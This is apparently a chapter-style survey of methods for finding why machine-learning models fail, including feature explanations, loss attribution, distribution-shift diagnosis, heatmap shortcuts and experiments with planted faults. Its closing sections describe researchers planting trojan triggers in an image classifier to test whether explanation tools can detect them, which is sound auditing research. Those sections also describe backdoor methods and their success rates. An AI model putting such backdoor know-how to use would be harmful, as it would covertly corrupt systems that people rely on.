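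One known cause is absorption, in which a specific feature takes over part of a broader one. A feature for mathematics may stay inactive on a text about algebra because a separate algebra feature is active instead. This can hide a failure condition. Suppose a language model answers 1,000 questions and gets 140 wrong, a base error rate of 14%. It gets 60 of the 200 mathematics questions wrong, and 50 of those errors are among the 100 algebra questions.

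| Slice | Questions | Errors | Error rate | Error coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All mathematics | 200 | 60 | 30% | 43% |
| "Mathematics" feature that misses half at random | 100 | 30 | 30% | 21% |
| "Mathematics" feature that misses all algebra | 100 | 10 | 10% | 7% |

If the feature misses questions at random, the error rate is right but the coverage is too low. If it misses algebra questions, an engineer who trusts its name would conclude that the model is better than usual at mathematics.

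Larger autoencoders made the problem somewhat worse. Average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 with about 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with about a million. These averages cover only features that were common enough to test and stayed active on short extracts. Tian and colleagues excluded 79% of the features at the larger size, so the average for all features could be quite different.

A feature's name can also be wrong from the start. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) checked automatic explanations of 16,384 features from a larger Gemma model. Three experts each judged about 100 features by hand, and a classifier extended those judgments to the rest. Across the experts' sessions, the estimated share of well-explained features ranged from 45% to 51%. Most of the others were noisy, meaning that the texts that activated them shared no clear pattern. The exact shares are uncertain because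 the classifier's labels often differed from those in a more carefully labelled reference set.

Automatic scores were a poor substitute for this checking. When Kim and colleagues used only the scores that language models and text comparisons gave to the explanations, they misclassified 58% of the noisy features in the reference set as well explained. The experts recognised far more of the noisy features, although the reference labels were not independent, because one of the researchers had made the final decision on each label.

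Some faults appear only when a person compares features. One feature activated on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", while another activated on "state". Each feature's explanation fitted its own examples, but an engineer who used the first feature to count errors on words beginning with "sta" would miss every error on "state".

Both studies examine features of language models without linking them to the models' mistakes. An engineer who describes failures with such features would have to make that link. The safest way is to use a feature only to choose a name, then collect new examples that fit the name, whether or not they activate the feature, and count the errors among them.

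## Tracing a rise in error to input features after deployment

A model that predicts how long an operation will take receives inputs such as the operating room and the type of anaesthesia. These inputs already have names, so nobody has to work out what they mean from pictures or sample texts. It is harder to find which input is responsible when the model's errors grow after deployment. The hospital may have renamed a room, a form may have stopped saving a field, or the surgeons may have become faster. Each cause needs a different repair, and a graph of the average error doesn't show which one occurred.

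### Attributing the loss instead of the prediction

Attributing the prediction can show that the room added 20 minutes to the forecast, but not whether those 20 minutes made the forecast better or worse. Attributing the loss shows whether the room increased or reduced the error, but it requires the correct answer for each case.

The two kinds of score can differ a great deal, as a small made-up model shows:

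predicted minutes = 60 + 30a + 20r.

Here a is 1 for a long type of procedure, and r is 1 for a particular room where operations take longer. Both are otherwise 0, and a feature counts as absent when it is set to 0. The loss is the squared error. Suppose the formula is exact when its inputs are correct, but a software fault records r = 1 for two operations that took place in other rooms. One was a short procedure that took 60 minutes, and the other was a long procedure that took 90.

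An attribution of the prediction gives r a score of +20 minutes in both cases. To attribute the loss, we need the loss for every set of features the model could have:

| Features present | 60-minute case (a = 0): prediction | Loss | 90-minute case (a = 1): prediction | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 0 | 60 | 900 |
| a | 60 | 0 | 90 | 0 |
| r | 80 | 400 | 80 | 100 |
| a and r | 80 | 400 | 110 | 400 |

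For the 60-minute case, the Shapley value of r (its average effect over the two possible orders) is

½ [400 − 0] + ½ [400 − 0] = 400,

so r receives the whole loss, as it should. For the 90-minute case it is

½ [100 − 900] + ½ [400 − 0] = −400 + 200 = −200.

The negative score makes r look helpful, although correcting r would cut the loss from 400 to 0. The score is negative because half of it comes from a situation that never arises, in which the model doesn't know that the procedure is long. The model then predicts 60 minutes for a 90-minute operation, and mistakenly adding 20 minutes brings the prediction closer to the actual time. The feature a receives ½ [0 − 900] + ½ [400 − 100] = −300. The two scores add up to −500, the change in loss from 900 to 400, so the arithmetic is correct even though the score for r is misleading.

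Averaging over many operations doesn't necessarily help. If two thirds of the wrongly recorded operations are long ones, the average score for r is zero. Tracking the score over time is safer. When r is recorded correctly, its score is −400 for a short procedure in that room, which takes 80 minutes, and −1,000 for a long one, which takes 110. The fault raises both scores by 800, to 400 and −200, so a graph of the score would jump for any mix of procedures, provided the mix didn't change over time.

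### A hospital model with a hidden fault

Lundberg and colleagues used graphs of this kind on a model that predicts how long a patient will spend in the operating room. Their data covered 147,000 procedures at two hospitals over four years, with 2,185 features for each. They trained the model on the first year and simulated deployment by running it on the other three.

Lundberg and colleagues swapped the labels of rooms 6 and 13 two thirds of the way through the hospital's data to imitate a common software fault. The swap was not visible in the average squared error because the two rooms handled only a small fraction of the procedures. But the share of the loss attributed to the "room 6" feature changed from negative to positive at that point. They note that checking only the inputs would also miss such a swap if the hospital used the two rooms equally often.

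The graphs also revealed two problems that the researchers had not introduced deliberately. One appeared shortly after the simulated deployment began, when the loss attributed to general anaesthesia rose sharply for a time. The researchers checked the hospital's records system and found that a broken link had left the anaesthesia field blank for some procedures at one hospital. This finding gives a usable failure condition, "procedures at that hospital with a blank anaesthesia field", and shows what to repair.

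The other problem developed gradually. One feature marks operations that treat atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, by destroying small areas of heart tissue. The feature reduced the loss at first but increased it by the end. During those years the hospital had adopted faster catheters and brought in specialised technicians, so these operations took less time than the model predicted. The small model above shows the same effect. If long procedures come to take 70 minutes instead of 90, the loss score for *a* rises from −900 to +300.

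In both cases the graph identified a feature and a time, and people then found the cause by asking what had changed at the hospital. This is a success, but the evidence has gaps. Lundberg and colleagues knew which of the 2,185 features to check for the planted swap, and they don't report how many other graphs show similar jumps without any fault. They also don't compare their method with a simple table of average error by room, which might have revealed the swap too because it separates the few affected procedures from the rest.

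Loss attribution has an advantage over the table when several features change together, because it is designed to separate their effects. It does this by filling in absent features with values from 200 other records, as if the features were independent. Some of the resulting combinations may describe operations that no hospital performs, but the model's errors on them still count towards the scores.

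### Pounds, kilograms and blood lead

Companies often feed one model's output into another, as when a bank's model uses a credit score from another company. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2021) presents a way to trace a result back through such a series. The method can also explain errors, by treating the loss as the last model in the series.

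The method multiplies each feature's contribution to the change in the prediction by the change in loss per unit of prediction. In the 90-minute case above, the features raise the prediction by 50 minutes and lower the loss by 500, which is −10 per minute. The 20 minutes from r therefore contribute −200 to the change in loss, and the 30 minutes from a contribute −300, the same as the Shapley values. The two methods agree exactly for a linear model with squared error, but in general this one is an approximation. It is faster than methods that treat the model as a black box, by a factor of about a hundred in the health study described next.

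Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths among people in a US national health survey, using data from 1999 to 2008, and tested it on data from 2009 to 2014. They deliberately introduced a fault by converting body weight from kilograms to pounds from 2011 onwards. The loss attributed to weight clearly revealed the fault among people who died, but not among those who survived. The model predicted a lower risk of death for people with higher weights, so the inflated weights moved its predictions for survivors closer to the correct outcome.

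The fault did reduce the loss for survivors, so this negative score is not misleading, unlike the −200 in the operating-room example. The failure condition must therefore include the outcome: "people who died and whose weight was in pounds". An engineer can use that condition to find and repair the fault, but not to warn about an individual prediction, because nobody yet knows who will die.

They also found a problem they had not introduced themselves. Attributions of the prediction to blood lead looked similar in the two periods, but attributions of the loss were much higher in the later one. To check this, they removed the blood lead values of the ten people in each period whose loss was attributed most to blood lead, and found that blood lead had harmed the predictions more in the later period. Removing the values is an intervention, so it gives better evidence than the graph alone.

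Ten people selected for their high scores reveal little about how much of the overall rise in loss came from blood lead. The earlier data were also the model's training data, and a model usually makes smaller errors on cases it has learned from, so loss would usually be higher on the later data even if the population hadn't changed. Comparing the later data with people from 1999 to 2008 whom the model had not seen would separate this effect from that of changes in the population.

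### Splitting a drop in accuracy into three parts

A model's error can also rise because it now receives more of the cases it has always predicted poorly. No feature is then faulty, and repairing the data will not help. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) proposes a method, DISDE, to distinguish this cause from a change in how the inputs relate to the outcome.

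Let P be the training population and Q the new one. For people with inputs x, write R_P(x) for the model's average loss in P and R_Q(x) for its average loss in Q. The two can be compared only for inputs that occur in both populations, so DISDE defines a shared population S, in which the frequency of x is proportional to

p(x) q(x) / [p(x) + q(x)],

where p(x) and q(x) are its frequencies in P and Q. The rise in loss is then the sum of three differences:

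1. average of R_P over S − average of R_P over P (more of the cases that were already hard);
2. average of R_Q over S − average of R_P over S (a changed relationship between inputs and outcome);
3. average of R_Q over Q − average of R_Q over S (cases that were rare or absent in training).

Suppose age is the only input, and a model has these error rates:

| | Training population | New population |
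|---|---|---|
| Share of people under 40 | 80% | 20% |
| Error rate under 40 | 10% | 10% |
| Error rate at 40 and over | 30% | 40% |
| Overall error rate | 14% | 34% |

Half of the shared population is under 40 and half is 40 or over. The model's error rate on this population is 20% with the old relationship and 25% with the new one. The error rate rises from 14% to 20%, then to 25%, then to 34%, so the three parts of the increase are 6, 5 and 9 percentage points.

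Nobody can write out these frequencies when there are many inputs, so DISDE trains a classifier to tell the training population from the new one. DISDE then weights each training case by the estimated probability that it came from the new population, and each new case by the estimated probability that it came from the training population. As a result, cases that could have come from either population count most.

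Cai and colleagues suggest a different response to each part. If the first is large, reweighting the existing training data may be enough. If the second is large, the model may need another input or new labelled data. If the third is large, engineers should collect the kinds of cases that were missing. The researchers also note that the boundary between the first and third parts can be arbitrary. In the example, both come from the same change in the age mix. The second part also doesn't measure how much a repair would lower the error rate. Bringing the error rate for people of 40 and over back to 30% would lower the overall rate from 34% to 26%, a drop of 8 points, while the second part is 5 points.

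"Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift" tested DISDE on models that predict from US census data whether a person has a job. One model, trained on data from West Virginia with education deliberately left out, was 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland. Education differs between the two states, and DISDE attributed much of the drop to a changed relationship between the input features and employment. Adding education raised the accuracy in Maryland to 70%.

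In another test, the training data included only people aged 25 or under. DISDE attributed most of the drop in accuracy on the general population to unfamiliar cases, and training on all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. When young people were merely over-represented, the first part of the drop was larger, and reweighting raised accuracy from 69% to 80%. These results are encouraging, but in each test the researchers already knew what had caused the drop.

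DISDE can also use a network's learned features in place of its inputs. Cai and colleagues used it this way to examine a training method that makes the features of old and new satellite photographs look alike. The method reduced the loss from unfamiliar features but increased the loss from a changed relationship between features and land use, so accuracy on the new photographs did not improve.

DISDE's main limitation for describing failures is that it identifies a type of change, not a feature. To identify age in the census test, the researchers looked at which input mattered most to the classifier that separated the two populations. This shows which feature changed most, which may not be the one that caused the errors. DISDE also needs some labelled cases from the new population, though fewer than retraining would.

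### Chest X-rays from another hospital

The inputs for a chest X-ray are pixels, and a list of changed pixels would not be useful. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) used heatmaps to investigate why networks that detected COVID-19 well did badly at new hospitals. They built their networks the same way as several published ones. The positive images were 408 X-rays collected from scientific articles and websites, and the 112,120 negative images came from a single US hospital. Any difference between the two collections therefore coincided with the diagnosis.

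The networks did well on new images from the same collections but lost half their performance on X-rays from the region of Valencia in Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish images also did badly on the original collections. DeGrave and colleagues checked other explanations, but simpler models had the same problem, and so did the original networks when the researchers counted Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of the disease.

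The heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs but often highlighted the edges of the image or the small markers that show left or right. These markers differed in style between the two collections. To test whether the network used the markers, the researchers swapped them between a positive and a negative image. The network's predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one.

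Pasting anything into an X-ray might change the output, so they also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive image's odds as much as the marker did, and only about four raised the negative image's odds more than the marker did. This control makes the result much more convincing than a heatmap alone. Moving the shoulders to the top of a negative image, where they usually appeared in positive ones, also raised the odds.

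These tests show that the network used the markers and shoulder position in the images tested, but not how much of the lost performance each cue explains. To measure that, someone would have to sort the Spanish images by marker style and count the errors in each group.

A test at another hospital can also miss a shortcut that works at both hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues found that positive and negative patients were positioned differently, and that the difference was the same in both datasets. A network that relies on positioning could therefore still use it in Spain, so some of the performance it kept there may not come from signs of disease either.

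Researchers can also check the data before training a model on them. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses networks that each detect a single cue, such as sharpness, and tests whether that cue alone separates positive from negative X-rays. Sharpness and contrast separated them in COVIDx, a public collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. The check covers only cues that someone thought of in advance.

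### Estimating the loss before the outcomes are known

The correct answers for new cases may arrive late or never. The survey model above predicts deaths, so its errors may not become apparent for years. Decker, Thon and colleagues (2024), in *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance*, therefore estimate the missing answers. Their method, explanatory performance estimation or XPE, has three steps:

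1. It matches new inputs with older, labelled ones using optimal transport, which finds the matching with the smallest total distance.
2. It assumes that each new case has the same label as its match.
3. It replaces some of the new case's features with those of its match, recalculates the loss, and repeats this for different sets of features to obtain Shapley values.

An absent feature is therefore one that still has its old value, and a high score means the change in that feature raised the estimated loss. If dirt on a camera lens makes a network read a 4 as a 9, XPE should give high scores to the specks that close the top of the 4 and low scores to those in the corners.

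The method assumes that the change altered the inputs but not the answers. Decker and colleagues prove a bound on the error in the estimate when this assumption fails. If the probabilities of the possible answers differ by at most ε between a case and its changed version, and the loss lies between 0 and 1, the estimated average loss is within 2ε of the true one. With ε = 0.05 and an estimated error rate of 20%, the true rate could be anywhere from 10% to 30%. But an engineer cannot measure ε without labels for the new cases.

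The researchers damaged images from four collections in eight ways, such as adding fog or specks. They then restored parts of each image and measured how well the scores predicted the recovery in the loss. For XPE, the average correlation ranged from 0.25 to 0.82, depending on the collection and the damage. The usual alternative, comparing ordinary attributions before and after the change, gave correlations between −0.01 and 0.32.

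The researchers also removed the 5% of pixels with the highest scores from each image and retrained the network. Only 20% of the performance drop remained for pictures of clothing, but 96% did for chest X-rays, so even scores that track the loss may not lead to a fix.

XPE also did well on speech. A network trained to recognise digits spoken by men was tested on sets of recordings with different proportions of female speakers. As that proportion rose, XPE assigned more of the loss to the frequencies at which male and female voices differ, while the methods based on ordinary attributions did not.

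The results were much weaker for tables of data. The researchers deleted a quarter of the values in one column, filled the gaps with the column's average, and compared the column's score with the actual change in loss. In seven of eight tests, the correlation for XPE was 0.12 or lower. Decker and colleagues emphasise that XPE and a variant based on the model's uncertainty did better than the alternatives, but a correlation that low is of little use for finding a faulty column.

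The assumption about labels matters for only some of the hospital's problems. XPE is well suited to records with a blank anaesthesia field, because the matching record would probably have the field filled in and a similar duration. But XPE would match a recent heart operation with an older one and use the older one's longer duration, so it would miss the error. It would probably miss the swapped rooms too, because each record would still look like an ordinary older one.

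### Watching attributions without any labels

A simpler approach is to monitor how the model uses its inputs and investigate when this changes. In *Explanation Shift*, Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023) calculate Shapley values for the model's predictions on held-out data from before deployment and on new data. They train a classifier to distinguish the two sets of Shapley values. If the classifier's AUROC is close to 0.5, the model is using its inputs as before. If the AUROC is higher, the classifier's coefficients show which features' attributions have changed.

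Comparing the distributions of Shapley values before and after deployment can reveal changes that checking each input separately would miss. In one experiment, the outcome depended on the product of two inputs, and the correlation between them changed from 0 to 0.2 while the distribution of each stayed the same. With 50,000 samples from before and after the change, tests on the individual inputs found no change, but the distributions of their Shapley values were clearly different. The method also ignores changes in inputs that the model doesn't use, which would otherwise cause false alarms.

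An alarm still doesn't mean the model is making more errors. Mougan and colleagues give the example of a model that adds two inputs, one between 0 and 1 and the other between 1 and 2. If the inputs swap ranges, the attributions change but the distribution of predictions doesn't. As long as the outcome is still the sum of the inputs, the model is as accurate as before.

Errors can also rise without triggering an alarm. If long procedures start taking 70 minutes instead of 90, the operating-room formula still adds 30 minutes for them. The attribution of the prediction stays the same while the squared error rises from 0 to 400. No method that uses only the inputs and the model can detect this, because neither has changed. Mougan and colleagues accept that predicting a decline in performance without labels has been proved impossible in general, and that their method doesn't change this.

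Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, report that attributions can also remain stable when the inputs change. They added noise to several datasets, including criminal justice records, and found that false positives rose sharply for some protected groups while the most important features stayed the same. They compared only which features ranked highest and in what order, so they would have found no difference even if every score had doubled. The result is a good reason not to monitor rankings alone, but it is weaker evidence against methods that compare the full distribution of scores.

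Zafar and colleagues recommend combining attributions with a test for changed inputs, an estimate of accuracy from the model's own confidence, and a simple decision tree that imitates the model. Their system flags the model for an audit if any check finds a problem. This should catch more faults than any single check would, but it will also raise more false alarms.

Engineers can already buy tools that track feature attributions, such as Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor and Google Vertex AI, both named by Decker and colleagues. Evidence about how well such tools work in practice is harder to find. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems*, held seven focus groups with practitioners because little was known about what companies record about their models. *DriftGuard* (2026) proposes using changes in Shapley values to diagnose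 faults in supply-chain forecasts and decide how to repair them, but it is a research framework and does not document faults found in daily use.

Labels often become available eventually. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) distinguishes checks made before a prediction reaches users from checks made once the outcome is known. An engineer could combine the two by using an alarm from the first kind of check to decide which cases to label first. For example, if the attributions for the anaesthesia field change, the engineer can look up the actual durations of a few hundred recent operations, some with the field filled in and some without, and compare the model's errors on the two groups.

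## Experiments in which the fault was planted

Lundberg and colleagues knew the room swap was a real fault because they had introduced it. They had only a plausible explanation for the heart operations, and another change at the hospital might have fitted their graph just as well. Most explanations of real failures have this weakness. When a heatmap highlights the snow behind a wolf, an engineer can judge whether the heatmap is right only by already knowing what the model depends on.

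Planting a fault avoids this problem. Researchers alter the training data so that a model learns to rely on a feature they have chosen, confirm that it does, and then test whether an explanation reveals that feature.

### Why an object's outline is a poor answer key

Some researchers instead compare heatmaps with outlines that people have drawn around the object. *Rethinking Explainer Trust* (Somani and Prasad, 2025) does this for nine attribution methods applied to the same ResNet-50. Overlap is the area that the heatmap and the outline share, divided by the area they cover together, so a perfect match scores 1. The table shows six of the methods on Pascal VOC.

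| Method | How it scores an image | Average overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | A refinement of Grad-CAM | 0.71 |
| Grad-CAM | Combines the activations of a late layer, weighted by their gradients | 0.70 |
| Integrated Gradients | Adds up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one | 0.55 |
| LIME | Hides random sets of superpixels and fits a linear model | 0.46 |
| Occlusion | Covers one patch at a time and records the change in output | 0.44 |
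| KernelSHAP | Hides sets of superpixels to estimate Shapley values | 0.40 |

A heatmap can have a low overlap score and still show correctly what the network relies on. Suppose a network recognises birds by the beak alone, and the beak takes up 5% of the bird. A heatmap that marks exactly the beak scores 0.05, while one that marks the whole bird scores 1 despite being wrong about the network. Somani and Prasad accept that poor overlap can come from either a flawed method or a faithful picture of a biased model. They mainly want to know whether heatmaps can replace hand-drawn outlines in training other models, and overlap is a sensible measure for that.

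The methods also disagreed with one another. On Pascal VOC, the overlap between Grad-CAM and LIME was often below 0.4 for the same network and images. At most one of two such heatmaps can be a complete account of what the network used, but we can't tell which from the outlines.

### Tags, stripes and blurred backgrounds

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks to sort X-rays of children's hands into five stages of development. In the altered training sets, X-rays from one stage, pre-puberty, carried an extra signal: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blur over the background. They repeated the experiment with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

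A network trained on tagged images might still ignore the tag, so they measured its reliance with a spurious score. They took images without the tag that the network had assigned to some other stage, added the tag, and counted how many moved to pre-puberty:

spurious score = P( answer with the tag = pre-puberty | answer without the tag ≠ pre-puberty ).

If adding the tag moves 900 of 1,000 such X-rays, the score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues called a network spurious if its score for a signal was above 0.85, and normal if its scores were below 0.1 for all three signals and every class. Because the score is measured by adding the tag, a high score shows that the network uses it. The score is also close to an error rate, since nearly every X-ray that moves ends up in the wrong stage. The planted failure condition is therefore "tagged X-rays of children who are not at the pre-puberty stage".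 The two thresholds leave out networks that rely moderately on a signal, as many real ones probably do.

The researchers then compared heatmaps using structural similarity, a score for how alike two images look. They read 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. Two of the four methods are new to this report. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over 50 noisy copies of the image, and Guided Backprop discards negative values as it passes the gradient back. In the table, "tag model" means a network that relies on the tag.

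| Heatmaps compared | What the score tests | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag model on tagged X-rays, against the tag's outline | Finding a known signal (higher is better) | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag model against normal model, on untagged X-rays | Finding an unknown signal (lower is better) | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Tag model against normal model, on tagged X-rays | False alarms (lower is better) | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
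| Normal model on tagged X-rays, against the tag's outline | False alarms (lower is better) | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

The heatmaps mostly mark the tag in an X-ray when the network relies on it (top row), but they also mark it when the network hardly uses it (bottom row). For the plain gradient, the scores are 0.65 for networks that rely on the tag and 0.56 for networks that don't. On the dog photographs the order reversed, with 0.71 for the tag models and 0.76 for the normal ones. An engineer who saw the tag marked would therefore have little basis for deciding whether the network relies on it. The heatmaps may be marking the tag's sharp, high-contrast edges whether or not the network uses them.

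Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the row for unknown signals that the methods do not reveal a tag that nobody suspects, but this row is harder to interpret. Scores of 0.35 to 0.39 count as weak similarity on the paper's own scale, so the two kinds of network produced quite different heatmaps for ordinary X-rays. We can't tell how much of that difference is due to the tag without a score for two normal networks trained separately. Only Guided Backprop gave clearly similar heatmaps, and earlier work had found that methods of its type are insensitive to the network's upper layers.

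The results for blur were much worse. The similarity between the heatmaps and the blurred region was only 0.13 to 0.21, even though the network relied on the blur and the image contained it. Blur removes detail across most of the picture, so a heatmap has no distinct object to mark. Another table in the paper's appendix, apparently of the same comparison, gives the blur models scores from 0.49 to 0.92. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but its main text and conclusions follow the lower figures.

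### Concepts and training images

Adebayo and colleagues also tested TCAV, which measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept that the user defines with example images. A linear classifier learns to separate the network's activations for these images from its activations for other images. This gives a direction in activation space, and TCAV checks whether moving in that direction raises the class score.

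TCAV revealed the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested those concepts explicitly, and it gave fewer false alarms than the heatmaps. It did not reveal the blur. When the researchers tested only the parts of the hand that a radiologist would examine, they found no significant difference between spurious and normal networks, so what TCAV can find depends on which concepts are tested.

Automatic concept discovery was little help. A method called ACE cuts images into segments and treats groups of similar segments as concepts. Its segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the images tested and was ineffective for stripes and blur.

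The researchers also tried explanations that rank training images by their influence on a prediction. When a network relies on the tag, the top-ranked images for a tagged X-ray tend to be tagged too, which would be a useful clue. But the tagged training images all belong to the pre-puberty class. A common quality measure counts how many of the top-ranked images share the test image's class, so it can improve when the network relies on the tag.

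### Why an image without the tag reveals so little

A made-up network shows the difficulty. Let its score for pre-puberty be

score(x) = b(x) + 5 × max(0, m(x) − 1),

where b(x) depends on the bones and m(x) measures how well the best-matching part of the image resembles the tag. With a tag in the picture, m might be 3, and the second term adds 10 to the score. Without one, m might be 0.2 and the second term is zero.

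A small change to any pixel leaves that term at zero, so it contributes nothing to the gradient. Covering part of the image doesn't help either, because a tag that is absent can't be removed. On every untagged X-ray, this network gives the same heatmap as one that uses only the bones. Shapley values computed by filling in missing regions from other X-rays could reveal the difference, but only if some of those X-rays carry the tag.

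*On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (Konstantinov, 2025) compared networks trained on clean data with networks trained on data that contained a shortcut, an easy spurious feature. The shortcut's effects were spread through the whole network. Shallow layers contributed mostly by encoding the spurious feature, and deep layers mostly by losing features relevant to the task. A network that has learned to detect the tag may therefore have learned less about bones, which could change its heatmap on an untagged X-ray, although the change would still not show a tag.

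Adebayo and colleagues therefore advise engineers to collect images that contain the suspected signal and compute attributions for the class associated with it. This is a workable way to confirm a suspicion. Their blinded user study, covered in the next section, tested whether people can detect such a signal without already suspecting it.

### A trained classifier in place of a human reader

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*. They agreed that people struggle to find unknown signals in explanations, but replaced the human reader with a classifier to test whether the explanations contain the information at all.

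Researchers trained networks to recognise shapes in two datasets of simple computer-generated images. The planted signals were a small square, a stripe and noise over the whole image. For each signal, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not. They then trained a classifier on explanations from 70 networks of each kind and tested it on single explanations from the remaining 60. For each explanation, the classifier had to decide whether the network relied on the signal. Its accuracy is called the explainer divergence score, and guessing would score 50%.

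This has a basis in information theory. With equal numbers of both kinds, the lowest possible average loss in bits is

1 − D,

where D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. If faulty and clean networks produce the same explanations, D is 0 and the classifier can only guess. If their explanations never coincide, D is 1 and the classifier can always be right. Real classifiers rarely came close enough to this limit for the loss to be a good estimate, so Cardozo and colleagues used accuracy instead.

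| Pictures | Planted signal | Heatmaps (Integrated Gradients) | Influential training images | Extracted concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Square | 79.9% | 88.7% | 71.5% |
| dSprites | Stripe | 83.1% | 88.1% | 70.7% |
| dSprites | Noise | 71.7% | 79.5% | 74.4% |
| 3dshapes | Square | 100% | 67.5% | 59.5% |
| 3dshapes | Stripe | 99.6% | 86.7% | 72.0% |
| 3dshapes | Noise | 98.7% | 70.3% | 56.9% |

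Every figure is above 50%. More surprisingly, the classifier did well on pictures that neither contained the signal nor belonged to the class associated with it. On 3dshapes, it identified the faulty networks from heatmaps of such pictures at least 98% of the time, although people could see nothing unusual in the heatmaps.

Cardozo and colleagues also found a weakness in the earlier measures. They made heatmaps of noise, which carry no information about the network, and their classifier scored 51% on them. But the noise scored 0.965 on similarity to a known signal, where an ideal heatmap scored 1.000. Adebayo and colleagues had reported near-zero similarity between two random images, so the score evidently depends on how a study prepares its heatmaps. A high similarity means little without a random heatmap for comparison.

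The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest, because their tests are different. The classifier was trained on 70 networks with the same fault and 70 without it, whereas an engineer usually has one network and no labelled examples of the fault. The classifier answers only yes or no, so it can't describe the conditions under which a network fails. It may also have detected a side effect of the altered training instead of the network's use of the signal. Cardozo and colleagues themselves suggest that a shortcut in one class can affect how a network extracts features in unrelated classes.

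Comparing several models can still be useful when they are available. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) notes that most work on shortcuts examines heatmaps one image at a time, without a statistical test over the whole dataset. Its method divides images into blocks, ranks the blocks by importance, and uses permutation tests to compare the rankings of three models. This shows where in the image the models differ, which is closer to a description than to a yes-or-no answer.

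### Sixteen attribution tools against an edge detector

The networks in these experiments did simple tasks or had only a few classes. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 faults in a ResNet-50 that sorts photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Each fault was a trojan, meaning that a particular trigger in the picture makes the network give a particular wrong answer. There were four triggers of each type:

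| Type of trigger | What changes in the picture | How often it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | A small image appears somewhere in the photograph | 92–98% |
| Style | The whole photograph takes on a different texture | 82–100% |
| Natural object | The photograph happens to contain a certain everyday object | 31–43% |

Accuracy on ordinary test photographs fell by only 2.9 percentage points. The natural objects are the most realistic type because networks learn similar associations from unaltered data.

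Casper and colleagues first tested 16 attribution tools on an easy task. They supplied photographs that already contained a patch trigger and measured the correlation between each heatmap and the patch's position. For comparison, they used an edge detector, which marks outlines in the photograph without using the network.

In both the ResNet-50 and a second network, only occlusion consistently beat the edge detector. The plain gradient, LIME, Shapley value sampling and two simpler methods that remove or shuffle features did modestly better than the edge detector on average. Most of the remaining tools, including layer-wise relevance propagation and Integrated Gradients, often did worse.

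Occlusion suits this task because covering the patch stops the error. It would work less well on a picture with two triggers if either alone could cause the error, because covering one would leave the other. Casper and colleagues also note that occlusion is known to work poorly on very small and very large features. Occlusion was among the lower-scoring methods in the comparison with object outlines, so a method's rank there is a poor guide to whether it can find a fault.

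Some tools may have been more faithful to the network than their scores suggest, though, because the correlation is a strict measure. The patches covered about 8% of the picture. If the network responds to only a quarter of the patch, a heatmap that marks exactly that quarter has a correlation of about 0.48 with the full patch. Even so, an engineer couldn't have found the patch with the tools that did no better than the edge detector.

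### Images made to reveal the trigger

An engineer looking for an unknown fault won't have pictures of the trigger, but feature synthesis doesn't need them because it constructs images that push the network towards a chosen answer. Casper and colleagues tested seven existing tools and two of their own. Some maximised the activation of a class's output unit or of internal units. Others produced patches that would make the network misclassify a photograph, either by changing the patch's pixels directly or by using an image generator to keep the patch recognisable. One of the new tools looked for real images that affect the network in the same way as these patches.

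For each trigger, 100 people saw the ten best images from one tool and chose the trigger from eight options. Separate groups judged each of the nine tools and a combination of them all, so 1,000 people took part. Random guessing would be correct 12.5% of the time.

With the best single tool, people gave the right answer 49% of the time. If everyone who did not recognise the trigger guessed at random, about 42% recognised it. None of the tools worked for the four style triggers. If people were guessing on those, they would have scored about 67% with the best tool on the eight patch and object triggers, which is fairly good.

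The way a tool constructed its images greatly affected its performance. Two tools visualised the same output unit and differed only in how they represented the image during optimisation, but one was among the best tested and the other showed no clear success. Visualising internal units was less effective than visualising the output unit. Casper and colleagues suggest this is because a trigger usually activates a combination of units, and each unit also responds to irrelevant features. This is a reason for caution about methods such as Barlow, which describe a failure by naming one learned feature at a time. The test was also run with CLIP in place of people, and CLIP performed worse.

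In some ways the test was easier than real debugging. The tools were given the wrong answer that each trigger caused, so they searched for the trigger of one class instead of 1,000. People chose the trigger from a list instead of describing it themselves. Casper and colleagues add that networks tend to learn planted triggers very strongly, so natural faults may be harder to find. They also caution that failing a test with 12 triggers and one style of question is not enough reason to dismiss a tool.

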